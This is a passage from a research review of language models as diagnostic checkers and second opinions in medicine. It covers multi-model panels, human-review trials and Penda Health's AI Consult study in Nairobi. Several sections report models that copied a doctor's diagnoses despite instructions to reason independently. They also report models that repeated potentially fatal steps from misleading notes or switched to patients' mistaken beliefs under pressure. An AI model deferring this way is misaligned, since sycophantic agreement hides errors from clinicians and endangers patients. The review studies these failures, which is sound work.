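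Gorbett and colleagues found a bigger difference when they used simple classifiers to read a model's judgement from its internal activity instead of its text. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

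The formula explains why so little changed. For two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a checker that is wrong only 5% of the time reduces shared errors to 2.9% and false alarms from half of all flags to about a quarter. The checker's accuracy can therefore matter more than who made the checker, although Kim and colleagues' findings suggest that a more accurate checker may also share more errors with a good first model.

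Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The user asks each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as "this infection is viral" and "this infection is not viral". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models both accept both, they share an error. But the test can't detect an error when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, and this kind of error is the most likely to mislead a doctor.

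### What a unanimous panel is worth

If two models aren't enough, a hospital could ask nine. Kohli calculated how many independent votes a panel of correlated models is worth:

independent votes = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of models. Nine models whose errors have an average correlation of 0.39 count as about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more such models could not raise that above about 2.6. By the same formula, the three models behind the Lahore traffic light would count as about 1.7 if their errors were equally correlated.

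Agreement between models is still evidence that an answer is right. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the majority vote over all the questions. But nine independent judges of that quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they agreed. A doctor who treats the models' unanimous answers as nearly certain would be wrong about one in eleven of them.

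A majority vote also often scores lower than the best model on the panel. On one of Kohli's three sets of questions, the panel scored 0.2 points above the best single model, but on the other two it scored 2.5 and 6.5 points below. In the study of Colombian law, 15 models voting together scored 84.3%, and the best one alone scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but a vote can't identify which one.

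Sometimes every model gets the same question wrong. When Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%), more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. All failed on 12.7% of graduate-level science questions when Chen removed the answer options and made the models write their own answers. Diagnosis is closer to these open-ended questions, because a patient's case doesn't come with a list of possible answers.

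Two models' explanations can make their agreement on a diagnosis look more convincing than it is. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared six models on clinical decisions. On average, two models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but the clinical concepts they cited overlapped by only about 9%. A doctor who reads two different arguments for the same diagnosis may well take them for independent confirmation. They could be, but the paper argues that models often produce an answer first and then reasons to fit it.

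### Reviewers that rewrite a treatment plan

A vote can only choose among the answers the models have already given, but a reviewing model can also add something the first model left out. The panels in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used reviewing models. NOHARM tests whether advice could hurt patients, using 100 real consultations in which primary care doctors at Stanford wrote to specialists with a question about a patient. Ten of the consultations concern infectious diseases.

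For each case, the researchers listed many possible actions, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated how appropriate each action was and how much harm would result from doing it inappropriately or leaving it out. For an uncomplicated urinary tract infection, an appropriate plan includes a urine test, a recommended antibiotic and advice about when to come back. A referral to the emergency department would count as an error.

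The researchers tested 31 models. The worst gave advice that could cause severe harm in 22.2% of cases, and the best did so in about 9%. Recommending only reassurance would have risked severe harm in about 29%. On 30 of the cases, the best model's safety score was 9.7 points above the average for ten internists who could search the internet but not use AI.

Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors. To catch one, a doctor or a second model has to think of the missing step independently, as with the mould that Grok didn't list.

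### One adviser and two guardians

In each panel, one model acted as adviser and wrote a plan. One or two others acted as guardians, instructed to review and revise the plan to avoid harm. Each guardian received everything the earlier models had written.

The researchers compared the panels by a safety score. With greater weights for more serious errors, the score for each case is:

safety = 1 − (total weight of errors, up to the weight of one severe error)/(weight of one severe error)

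A case with one severe error scores zero, and a case without errors scores 100%. The five best three-model panels scored 8.0 points higher than the five best single models (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 12.1) and 4.9 points higher than the five best pairs. An 8-point gain is equivalent to preventing a severe error in 8 of 100 cases that had no other errors.

That comparison is biased in favor of the panels. The researchers tried roughly 145 combinations but only 31 single models, and the best results from a larger set will look better partly by luck. They also used the same 100 cases to pick the winners and to measure the gain.

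The evidence for mixing models is somewhat stronger, because the panels compared all had three steps, so extra steps can't explain the differences in their safety scores. The researchers scored diversity from 1, for three copies of one model, to 3, for three models from three companies. Each additional point of diversity was associated with a safety score about 5 points higher.

But a mixed panel is also more likely to contain at least one strong model, and much of the apparent benefit of diversity could come from that model correcting the plans of weaker ones. The best panel began with Llama 4 Scout, a fairly weak open model, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and then LiSA 1.0, a system that searches a medical knowledge base. LiSA's searches gave the panel information that the other two models didn't have, so its value may come from the knowledge base rather than the model.

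LiSA belongs to the medical publisher AMBOSS, which didn't fund the study. According to AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026), researchers released a fully revised version of NOHARM in July 2026, and LiSA again came first. This claim calls for caution because AMBOSS is reporting on its own product.

### More caution can mean more harm

A guardian could make a plan look safer by deleting anything doubtful. NOHARM measures this tendency with a restraint score, the share of recommended actions that are clearly appropriate rather than debatable. Models with more restraint tended to include fewer necessary actions (correlation −0.69), and safety was highest at intermediate levels of restraint.

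GPT-5 had made few recommendations, and its safety score improved when the researchers prompted it to suggest more. The same kind of change made Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe, because it already recommended a lot. A single instruction such as "be careful" therefore can't suit every model. A guardian that removes a blood culture as unnecessary may also do more harm than one that leaves in a useless test.

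Mixed panels were safer without giving more debatable advice. Restraint rose by about 2.6 points for each point of diversity, though the uncertainty range extends almost to zero. NOHARM's scoring excludes financial cost, so a needless but harmless test has little effect on its results.

Shared errors could also affect the answer key. The researchers used eight language models to generate the list of possible actions, which physicians then reviewed. If all eight models and the physicians overlooked a useful test, no model would lose points for leaving it out.

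The results on infection come from only ten cases, too few for a reliable error rate. The patients were also outpatients whose doctors could wait for a written reply. A gain on these cases may not carry over to someone with sepsis, who could need a decision before three rounds of advice are complete.

### One model in five specialist roles

*First, do NOHARM* compared different models in a panel. In another benchmark, *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), each of eight models played every specialist in a simulated hospital meeting. The 190 cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine* series that includes the toothpick case.

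The model first chose up to five specialist roles, such as infectious disease and radiology, and wrote a separate opinion in each. It then combined these opinions into a report and voted on the report in each role. A "no" vote had to include an objection, which could lead to a revision and another vote, for up to five rounds. The model then wrote a final opinion.

All the roles agreed on 39.6% of reports in the first round and on 97.8% by the end. In disputed cases, 83.1% of first-round "no" votes changed to "yes" in the second round, while 7.4% of "yes" votes changed to "no".

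This could mean that the revisions dealt with the objections, or that the model tends to agree once it is given a revised text. Because nearly every case ended in agreement, consensus can't be used to separate good reports from bad ones. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, voted "no" in every role in the first round of all 190 cases and then reached consensus in about 98% of them, so a doctor couldn't use its first-round votes to tell which reports were bad either.

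*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found a similar problem when one model answered the same question 50 times. In 77% of trials on graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers matched, and in 48% of those trials the majority answer was wrong. Agreement was only weakly correlated with accuracy. Giving the same model five job titles may produce more varied answers than repeating a question, but it adds no medical knowledge.

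### What the meeting added

Bokov and colleagues compared the final report with the opinion the model had written earlier in its main specialist role. The final report scored higher on all five criteria that applied to both, with the largest gains in setting priorities, keeping to the facts of the case and reasoning coherently.

Each meeting used only one model, so differences between model families can't explain this improvement. The final report drew on several opinions and rounds of review, and used far more computation than a single opinion. A complete meeting took an average of 107,000 tokens per case with free-form reports and 133,000 with a fixed structure. Bokov and colleagues acknowledge that such gains can't automatically be credited to the discussion. They cite research outside medicine in which debate had a much smaller advantage when the comparison model could use extra computation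 to answer several times and take the most common answer.

*AI Consilium* also cites a large test of medical AI agents that found only moderate gains in accuracy while using more than ten times as many tokens. In its own evaluation, the choice of model affected scores much more than the report format did. GPT-5.6-Sol, the best of the eight models, averaged 2.77 out of 3 for its structured final reports, and the worst averaged 2.20. Switching between free-form and structured reports never changed a model's average by more than 0.07.

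The scores are also less informative about diagnosis than about presentation. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, assigned them after the researchers had adjusted its instructions to match physicians' ratings. On the criterion that covers agreement with the true diagnosis, its scores still differed from the physicians' by an average of 1.67 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Giving every report a score of 1.5 would have produced an average difference of at most 1.5. The 1.67 figure may include penalties for reports GPT-OSS-120B failed to score, but the scores are still a poor basis for deciding whether the meeting improved the diagnosis. GPT-OSS-120B was also one of the eight models in the test, so it graded its own reports.

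Infectious disease was the main specialty in 199 of the 1,520 meetings (13.1%), second only to neurology. But the published averages combine all specialties, so they don't show whether the meetings helped infectious disease patients more or less than others.

### Right answers that a reviewer spoils

A reviewer can correct wrong answers but also spoil right ones. CORA's users did both, and the counts let us compare the two. The averages in *First, do NOHARM* and *AI Consilium* don't separate corrections from new errors. If all the errors were equally serious, a panel that corrected 12 plans and spoiled 4 would get the same average as one that corrected 8 and spoiled none.

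There is good reason to expect a second check to turn some correct answers into wrong ones. Bokov and colleagues cite research showing that pressure to reach consensus suppressed a correct minority opinion. In the study of first visits to Nigerian clinics, language models sometimes gave a wrong diagnosis even after seeing a correct prediction from a statistical program. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) also cites two tests, outside medicine, in which even strong models detected few of the errors they were asked to find.

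The danger is probably greatest for rare infections. Suppose the first model correctly suggests *Aspergillus*, but the reviewer, in line with most of its training text, rates bacterial pneumonia as more likely. If the reviewer only flags its disagreement, the doctor sees both diagnoses and can order the test for the mould. But if the reviewer rewrites the plan and the doctor sees only the final version, the doctor won't know that the first model suggested *Aspergillus*.

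## Doctor first or model first: trials of human review

A doctor can review a model's diagnosis, or a model can review a doctor's. In either case, the first answer may sway the reviewer. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements after an earlier trial had given a puzzling result.

### Why access to GPT-4 barely helped

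In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six vignettes about real patients. The vignettes had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have been trained on them. Half the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. The others had only their usual resources.

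The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same vignettes.

The doctors may have written poor prompts, whereas the researchers had refined theirs beforehand. They may also have stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

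The scoring may also have favored the model. Each vignette was worth 19 points: 3 for naming three plausible diagnoses, 12 for listing the findings for and against them, 2 for the final diagnosis and 2 for the next steps. A doctor who chose the wrong final diagnosis but earned every other point would still score 89%. GPT-4 led the doctors without it by 16 percentage points, or about 3 points out of 19. A model could gain that many points by writing fuller lists of findings than a hurried doctor, even if it did no better on the rest.

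### The two orders compared

Everett and colleagues used the same six vignettes and scoring. They recruited 70 US doctors, 39 of them residents (still in specialist training) and 31 senior. Nearly all worked in internal medicine. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to act as a partner that would do its own analysis of the case, compare it with the doctor's and criticize each diagnosis.

The 27 doctors in the model-first group read GPT-4's analysis before writing their own answers. The 43 doctors in the doctor-first group answered using conventional resources, pasted the vignette and their answers into the system, and then kept or revised those answers.

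| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then the model's second opinion | 82% |
| Model first, then the doctor | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The paper gives the model's own score as 87% in its results and 90% in its abstract. Neither group of doctors did significantly better or worse than the model. The 3-point difference between the doctor-first and model-first groups could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was large enough to reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more.

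The 75% is the score of the doctor-first group's initial answers, not of a separate group, so part of their improvement could have come from a second look at the case. A second look can't explain the model-first group's score, because those doctors submitted only one set of answers. However, doctors who knew a second opinion was coming may have put less effort into their first attempt.

Doctors who read the model's analysis first had a clearer advantage on the final diagnosis and next steps, scoring 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). These items are closest to what happens to a patient, but they make up only 4 of the 19 available points. The model offered five diagnoses and seven next steps, while the doctors had to supply only three of each, so a doctor could do well by choosing from its lists.

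In the doctor-first group, the score for these items rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the doctor saw the second opinion. Eleven of the 12 falls were by a single point.

Because the model usually did well, the trial favored whichever order led doctors to follow it more. The trial can't show which order would protect patients when the model is wrong. Testing that would require planted errors, as in the first Lahore trial, with doctors randomly assigned to each order.

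### A second opinion that copied the first

In the doctor-first order, GPT-4 was instructed to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it often didn't. To test this, Everett and colleagues took 29 cases from each group, matched by vignette, and checked whether all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list.

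| | Model had not seen the doctor's answers | Model had seen them |
|---|---|---|
| All the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's list | 3% | 48% |
| All the doctor's next steps appeared in the model's list | 24% | 52% |

This is called anchoring, the pull of an early answer on later judgment. It is hard to avoid because telling the model to ignore the doctor's diagnoses doesn't remove them from the text it uses to write its answer. Everett and colleagues also suggest that training may contribute, because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly.

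The sample came from only two of the vignettes, and the researchers planned the analysis after seeing the transcripts. The comparison doesn't show whether the copied diagnoses were wrong. But the gap between 3% and 48% is too large to be sampling error.

Anchoring makes a model's agreement with a doctor less informative. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly. A model working independently might agree with 64 of the correct diagnoses and only one of the 20 wrong ones, so fewer than 2% of their agreements would be wrong. A model given the doctor's diagnoses first might agree with 76 of the correct ones and ten of the wrong ones. About 12% of their agreements would then be wrong, and half the doctor's mistakes would go unchallenged.

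In the fungal pneumonia case, a doctor might have entered "bacterial pneumonia" along with the patient's findings. If the model had built its list of diagnoses around that suggestion, the doctor could have taken the list as confirmation, and nobody would have tested for the mould.

### Newer models and mistaken doctors

Anchoring is weaker in some newer models. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight models, with various reasoning settings, on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The study added notes from an imaginary doctor that either included the right diagnosis or left it out.

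Notes that included the right diagnosis made every model version more likely to list it, by 20.4 percentage points on average, though the models may have copied it from the notes. Notes that omitted it lowered the average rate at which the models listed it by 5.4 points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, 10.4 for GPT-5 without reasoning, between 1.7 and 4.4 for GPT-5 at higher reasoning settings, and essentially zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

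The misleading notes also contained harmful next steps, some of which physicians had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs, and the average across all versions was 32%. Discarding every step that appeared in half the runs or fewer cut the average to 5% and kept 73% of the helpful steps. A simpler remedy was to add a sentence stating that the doctor was not confident, which restored the accuracy that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash had lost in listing the right diagnosis.

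A model that resists bad arguments may also resist good ones. When the imaginary doctor argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o dropped a correct answer 97% of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning did so 6% to 7% of the time, but it accepted a valid correction in only 26% to 28% of cases. GPT-4o's agreement after an argument is therefore almost useless as a check, and a doctor may still be right when GPT-5 disagrees.

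Patients can sway models too. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), models switched to a patient's mistaken belief in 23.2% of conversations after three rounds of pressure. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted a patient's belief that was close to the true diagnosis in only 15.7% of cases, but it changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%, so pressure could change its answer even when it didn't accept the patient's.

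### What later trials found

Most later trials found that doctors did better with a model than without one. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that in the Lahore trial of 58 doctors, those using GPT-4o did much better than those without it, but still scored 11.5 points below the model alone. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026) reports a similar pattern for kidney disease. It measured how often the right diagnosis was among the first three, and doctors without the model had no other resources.

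| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 87% |
| Lahore | 43% | 71% | About 83% |
| Kidney disease | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The rows use different cases and measures, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. None of these results is specific to infections.

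There are exceptions to the pattern. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), students who used a model diagnosed more accurately than either the model alone or students without it. In another trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors made decisions about patient care, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. They also took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone, according to Bokov and colleagues.

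Bokov and colleagues also summarize two systematic reviews from 2026. On average, clinicians with a language model did better than clinicians without one on several measures of diagnosis, but the size of the benefit varied with the model, study design and type of case. The reviews also found a substantial risk of bias, including from unpublished negative results.

A review of 106 experiments, many outside medicine, by Vaccaro and colleagues similarly found that people with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites this review.

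### Two views of human review

Some argue that a doctor must review every diagnosis because models make mistakes that only a person at the bedside can catch. Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without a doctor, since clinicians had already selected and summarized the information in the vignettes. *Beyond autonomy*, a 2026 opinion article, similarly argues for AI "teammates" that preserve clinical judgment. If this view is right, doctors using a model should catch enough of its errors to outperform the model alone.

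The opposing view is that a doctor who overrides a more accurate model will often replace a right answer with a wrong one. Supporters can cite comparisons like one in Medical Economics, in which a Microsoft system solved about four times as many difficult cases as physicians did. But those physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, and the comparison didn't test doctors reviewing the system's answers. If this view is right, doctors with a model should score below the model alone, mainly because they reject good advice.

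The four trials in the table fit the second prediction better, though the gap in the trial by Everett and colleagues was small enough to be due to chance. The counts published by Chanda and colleagues show how such a gap can arise. CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions about skin disease, but the physicians who reviewed its answers were right in only 82.6%. They avoided 31 of CORA's 92 errors but gave a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions it got right.

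change in accuracy from review = (31 − 67)/736 = −4.9 percentage points

The physicians rejected about 34% of CORA's wrong answers and failed to adopt about 10% of its right ones. At those rates, review would improve on a model's accuracy only if the model were wrong more than about 24% of the time. Even without improving accuracy, review could benefit patients if, on average, avoiding a model error did more than twice as much good as losing a right answer did harm. That is plausible if the reviewer catches a missed case of sepsis and the lost answers concern mild rashes.

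Doctors trusting AI too little can be as much of a problem as trusting it too much. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described an experiment in which 227 radiologists gained no accuracy on average from an AI that outperformed most of them, because they gave its readings too little weight. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Rajpurkar proposes letting AI handle the cases where its confidence is high and leaving the rest to doctors. For language models, this would depend on confidence scores that often fail to identify wrong answers.

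These results favor the second view for written cases with complete information. They don't refute the first, because the main reasons for having a doctor review the diagnosis are that the doctor can examine the patient and notice when the record is wrong, and neither is possible with a vignette.

### Keeping the two judgments separate

A third option is to combine independent judgments from the doctor and the model, so that neither reviews the other. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a simple version on ten sets of yes-or-no decisions, four of them medical but none about infections. A person and an AI each decided alone, and if they disagreed, a second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer broke the tie. On average, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice.

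In every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person wrong in about 21, and the person was right and the AI wrong in about 13. The averages reported by Berger and colleagues imply roughly these results for the 34 disagreements:

| How the disagreement ends | Right decisions out of 34 |
|---|---|
| The person's first answer stands | 13 |
| The person sees the AI's advice and decides | 17 or 18 |
| A second person decides independently | 21 |
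| The AI's answer stands | 21 |

People who saw the advice rejected it in about 14 of the 21 cases where it was right and accepted it in about 3 of the 13 where it was wrong. Adding a second person corrected this imbalance but did no better than always following the AI. The method needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases and was less accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong.

Combining whole lists of diagnoses gave a more encouraging result. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 vignettes from an online platform where doctors practice diagnosis. They combined 40,762 lists of diagnoses by doctors with lists from five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Software converted each diagnosis to a standard medical code, so that different names for a disease counted as the same answer, and then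 added up the votes:

score of a diagnosis = sum of (weight of each source)/(rank that source gave it)

More accurate sources had greater weights. Suppose a doctor with a weight of 1 lists only malaria, and a model with a weight of 1.2 lists typhoid first and malaria second. Typhoid scores 1.2 and malaria scores 1 + 1.2/2 = 1.6, so malaria ranks first in the combined list even though the model has the greater weight.

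Mixed groups of doctors and models did better than doctors alone or models alone. All five models together outperformed 85% of the doctors, yet adding a single doctor to a model still improved the result. Mixing also helped in infectious diseases, one of the five specialties the researchers analyzed separately.

The improvement came from differences in what doctors and models missed. The best model left the right disease out of its top five in 34% of cases, and an individual doctor named it in about 30% of those. In 100 cases, a doctor would supply about 10 of the 34 diagnoses that the model missed. Doctors listed the right disease in 51% of all cases, so a doctor would have supplied about 17 if their errors had been unrelated to the model's. The number is lower because some cases are hard for both doctors and models.

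These figures may not hold for today's models. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two groups of doctors on 40 cases. The model alone was right in 13, while neither group was mostly right in any case the model missed. With the model's help, doctors solved many of the cases they had previously missed. But as models improve, doctors have fewer errors to catch, at least on written cases.

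Zöller and colleagues also acknowledge that the platform's choice of cases probably makes the benefit look larger than in practice. No doctor in the study saw a model's answer, so the result supports combining independent opinions more than having one person review a model's advice.

### What a reviewer needs to catch a wrong infection diagnosis

Some experimental evidence supports having doctors form a judgment before they see the model's answer. The studies of mixed groups show that independent opinions can improve accuracy, including for infections. But Everett and colleagues found no overall advantage for doctors who answered first, and no trial described here compared the two orders when the model was wrong. The idea that an earlier judgment would help a doctor reject a wrong infection diagnosis is therefore an inference.

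A doctor can keep both judgments independent by writing down a diagnosis and then giving the model only the patient's findings. Some doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues did this by mistake, pasting in the vignette without their answers. Lopez and colleagues recommend asking easily swayed models for a list of diagnoses before sharing the doctor's list.

All these experiments used written cases or images, so the value of access to the patient is also an inference. A doctor at the bedside can ask about floodwater or a recent trip, look for a rash and see whether the patient is getting worse. In one of Everett and colleagues' vignettes, GPT-4 stated that a patient had a fever, although the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C). A participant noticed, and the model corrected itself. If the recorded temperature had been wrong, someone would have had to take it again to find the error.

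These trials also didn't test how much time a reviewer needs. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent an average of 10.5 minutes on each case when the model went first and 11.5 minutes when the doctor went first, but the researchers didn't give some doctors more time than others. A doctor with two minutes would probably find it harder to form a separate opinion and compare it with the model's.

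The trial evidence on further testing covers only the decision to order a test. The second opinion raised doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps by 14.9 percentage points, but nobody carried out those steps or saw the results. Bayes' rule implies that a result would expose a wrong diagnosis, provided the test can distinguish the competing diseases. If the model suggests bacterial pneumonia and the doctor suspects *Aspergillus*, a white cell count would settle little because it may be high in both. A galactomannan test on lung fluid could change the probabilities enough to change the treatment.

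## A model that checks clinicians in Nairobi clinics

The trials of human review used written cases, but Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model as a reviewer during real visits. Penda's more than 100 clinical officers handle over 1,000 visits a day. Clinical officers train for three years and then spend a supervised year as interns. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record while the clinician was still writing it.

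### Green, yellow and red

In the tool described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a check runs whenever the clinician fills in and leaves one of five parts of the record: vital signs and main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis, or medication. The software sends the model the record so far, along with instructions that include points from Kenyan guidelines and examples of each colour. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. Clinicians with the tool got 155,450 responses over 20,589 visits, or about 7.5 per visit.

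| Colour | What the clinician sees | Example in Penda's instructions to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | A tick | A urinary tract infection diagnosed from typical symptoms and a positive urine test |
| Yellow | A bell, which the clinician can ignore | Only three days of amoxicillin for mild pneumonia |
| Red | A pop-up, which the clinician has to acknowledge | A four-year-old with a severe headache and high fever, and no record of a check for signs of meningitis |

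The clinician makes every decision and can leave the record unchanged even after a red alert.

Penda reached this design by trial and error. An earlier version responded only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

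Early tests also produced too many red alerts about missing details in the patient's history, so Penda made the threshold more lenient to keep clinicians from ignoring the alerts. But a more lenient threshold may mean no red alert appears when an important detail is missing, such as a recent trip to a malarial area.

### Red alerts for two children

One patient, a 17-month-old, had developed diarrhoea that morning. The child had no fever or dehydration and was breastfeeding well. A stool sample contained mucus but no blood or parasites. The clinician diagnosed gastroenteritis and prescribed rehydration salts, zinc and five days of metronidazole, a drug for certain parasites and bacteria.

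The treatment check came back red. According to the alert, metronidazole is not indicated for uncomplicated gastroenteritis without a protozoal infection (one caused by single-celled parasites). The recommendation was to stop the drug and continue fluids and zinc. The clinician deleted the metronidazole and specified 115 ml of rehydration solution after each loose stool. That is 10 ml per kilogram for the 11.5 kg child, the dose in the guidance Penda had given the model.

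The clinician could easily check this alert because the stool result was already in the record. In a second example, a child aged two and a half had vomited four times, and the clinician diagnosed acute bacterial tonsillitis. A blood test showed anaemia, which the clinician had not listed. After a red alert flagged the omission, the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

Korom and colleagues present this as a success, and the anaemia did need attention. But the alert included no warning about the tonsillitis diagnosis, although the strep test was negative and, according to the notes, the patient had no fever and no redness or pus in the throat. Penda had instructed the model to flag unlisted anaemia, which may explain why it flagged nothing else. The model may also have anchored on the clinician's diagnosis, which it received along with the findings. A clinician who corrected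 the anaemia could easily have assumed that the model had found nothing else wrong.

### Errors in the records

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran the same checks without showing them the results. The study's abstract reports 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits on a scale of 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

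The main results cover visits from 1 March onwards. Korom and colleagues report relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error, from which the approximate absolute rates follow. For diagnosis, the tool avoided one error in every 18.1 visits:

absolute reduction = 1/18.1 = 5.5 percentage points

error rate without the tool = 5.5/0.16 = about 35%

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
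|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The physicians also noted what was wrong with each record. Key details of the history were missing from 69.1% of records without the tool and 58.9% with it. Key tests were missing from 36.5% without the tool and 32.9% with it, and the main diagnosis was probably incorrect in 26.5% without it and 23.2% with it.

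The results most relevant to infection are weaker. The physicians considered antibiotics inappropriate in 24.7% of visits without the tool and 21.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). The error most likely to kill a patient with sepsis is failing to send them to a higher level of care when they need it. The share of patients this happened to was nearly the same without the tool (11.1%) and with it (10.7%).

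The colours helped identify errors in diagnosis and treatment but not in tests. The table shows how often the physicians found an error for each colour of the last check.

| Last colour | Diagnosis | Treatment | Choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |

A green tick still left a one-in-five chance of a diagnostic error, so a clinician shouldn't take it as confirmation. The last column is more worrying for infections that need a special test, like the fungal pneumonia after influenza. The physicians' ratings were unreliable, though, so some of the errors they found under a green tick may be matters of opinion. When two physicians rated the same record, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

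### What coaching changed

At first, clinicians with the tool left at least one red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda responded with coaching from colleagues and told clinicians how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

The tool's effect on errors grew as well. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors, but both results were compatible with no effect. After coaching began, the reductions were 16% and 13%.

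Coaching may not be the only reason the two periods differed. During the first month, Penda also sped up the software and revised the instructions, and the red alerts were not always visible. Chance could also explain part of the difference.

Clinicians appeared to learn from the alerts. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which at least one first check was red fell from 45% to 35%, so they were avoiding some problems before any alert appeared. They may have become better clinicians, or learned what to write in a record to avoid a red alert. Penda rewarded them for clearing red alerts, which encouraged both.

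GPT-4.1's ratings of the records support the second explanation. They showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could arise if clinicians had adapted their records to a language model.

### Better records or better care

The physicians judged only what the clinicians had written, and clinicians with the tool wrote more. By the end of the study, their median note was about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. A clinician who checked a child's neck for stiffness but didn't record it would get a worse rating than one who recorded the same check. Fuller notes probably explain some of the improvement in history and examination, which was the largest of the four. They can't explain cases like the deleted metronidazole, where the treatment itself changed.

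OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and writing, and selected the physicians who rated the records. Most of the other authors worked for Penda. Because the physicians didn't know which group a record came from, neither company could easily have influenced individual ratings. The analysis code is public, but the patient data are not.

Random assignment within clinics did not produce perfectly matched groups. One of Penda's three regions accounted for 43% of visits with the tool and 34% of those without it. Adjusting for the clinic, the clinician and the type of patient barely changed the results for diagnosis and treatment. It reduced the improvement in history-taking from 32% to 25%, and the result for tests was no longer statistically significant.

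Patients didn't report a clear benefit. When called eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (*p* = 0.23). Fewer than four in ten patients answered the call.

Patients' behaviour may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who got inappropriate medication were less likely to look for further care outside Penda (7.9%) than those who got only appropriate medication (12.3%), perhaps because some were satisfied with an antibiotic they didn't need.

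### A randomized trial of patient outcomes

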